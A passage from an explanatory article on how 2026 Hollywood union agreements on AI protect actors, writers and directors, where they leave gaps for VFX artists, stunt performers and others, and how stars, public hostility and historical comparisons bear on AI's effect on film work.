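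RedShark News (2026) reports that union leaders expect this to confine Synthetics to a few edge cases. They may be right about leading roles, because the open-ended damages remove much of the saving. But an arbitrator may have to decide whether a lower budget counts as "value" to a film, and the definition of a Synthetic excludes any character with a human actor's voice. Every voice in *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is human, so a studio could probably make a film the same way and hire actors only to record the voices.

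| What a studio wants to do | What the 2026 terms require |
|---|---|
| Show Cruise and Pitt in a fight they never filmed | Both men's consent |
| Cast an invented AI actor with a generated voice | Notice, bargaining and "significant additional value" |
| Generate a character and hire a human to voice it | The rules on Synthetics do not apply |
| License old scripts or performances for AI training | Written notice, and a discussion if the union asks |
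| Generate a collapsing building | Nothing in the writers' or actors' AI terms |

Directors also have a new agreement. It reinforces their creative authority over AI-generated footage and makes employers pay for training in new skills, according to Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026). Christopher Nolan, Reese's example of a great film-making talent, is the president of their union. In a statement from the DGA (2026), he said one of the union's aims was for members to "remain secure as AI continues to impact our industry", and he thought the union had achieved this.

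None of these three agreements does much for visual effects artists or script readers, who are among the most exposed. The rules on replicas may not apply to stunt performers if a model copies only the movement from their footage and gives the fighters new faces and bodies, because nobody will recognise the original performers. Performers in micro-dramas also have little protection. If a major studio began making micro-dramas on more than an experimental basis, the actors' union could ask for talks, but if those failed it could only publish recommendations for performers to consider.

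Most importantly, the contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Kavan Cardoza can generate a cast for his YouTube series without negotiating with anyone. The agreements can slow how quickly studios replace people and set a minimum for some fees, but they cannot stop audiences from watching work made elsewhere. They might even give outsiders a slight advantage, since they require only the studios to get consent, give notice and pay minimum fees.

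### Stars, photographers and broadcasters

GamesRadar+ writer Bradley Russell expected stars and public hostility to prevent an AI takeover, and so far he has been partly right. His example was Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actor created by Eline van der Velden. When van der Velden suggested that a talent agency might sign Norwood, several actresses called for a boycott of any agency that did. Norwood has since released a music video, but Jake Kanter, who writes about AI for the trade publication Deadline, called her "a fantastic bit of marketing and not much else". Judging by the actors' new rules on Synthetics, performers can also turn hostility into enforceable terms.

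Stars disagree about AI. Ben Affleck built and sold an AI company. Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, will appear in the film *As Deep as the Grave* as an AI-generated version of himself, with his family's support. A star who refuses to be copied protects their own job and perhaps those of other actors, but few stars have threatened to leave a film because software drew the background.

Public hostility may also make people hide their use of AI rather than give it up. Winer told Newsday that none of his film students wanted to be identified or have their AI projects shown, because the reaction on social media was so destructive. A studio that feared the same reaction could follow Kuwahara's "don't ask, don't tell" and keep using AI. Russell's argument therefore holds for the people named on a film's poster but is rather weak for everyone else in the credits.

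In *This Hollywood Writer Says 'It's Over.' He's Half Right*, the cinematographer Luc Forsyth compared AI's effect on film to what the internet did to photojournalism and what YouTube did to broadcasting. The two comparisons involve different kinds of loss. The internet let publishers get news photographs from many more people, often for little or nothing, so a staff photographer became harder to justify. A writer whose fee falls because a cheap draft exists is in a similar position. YouTube competed with the networks for viewers rather than supplying them with cheaper programmes, and most of its videos looked nothing like television. By that precedent, outsiders' AI films could take work from Hollywood crews without ever being "indistinguishable" from a studio release.

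The comparison is also partly hopeful, because YouTube created work as well as destroying it. Of the 114 creator, podcast and digital media companies that Los Angeles County's analysts examined, 67 are based in the county. Adam Fowler, whose firm helped produce the analysis, said that digital and lower-budget formats draw on the same crews, stages and suppliers as film and television. A series that one person generates with AI at home would not draw on them.

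Politano prefers a comparison with recorded music, which became so easy to copy and share that its price collapsed. Metallica and the record companies won their lawsuits against the file-sharing service Napster, but listeners ended up paying about as much for a month of nearly all music as they once had for one album. Musicians adapted by using recordings to advertise concerts, where they could still charge admission, but film editors and camera assistants have no equivalent live event to sell tickets to.
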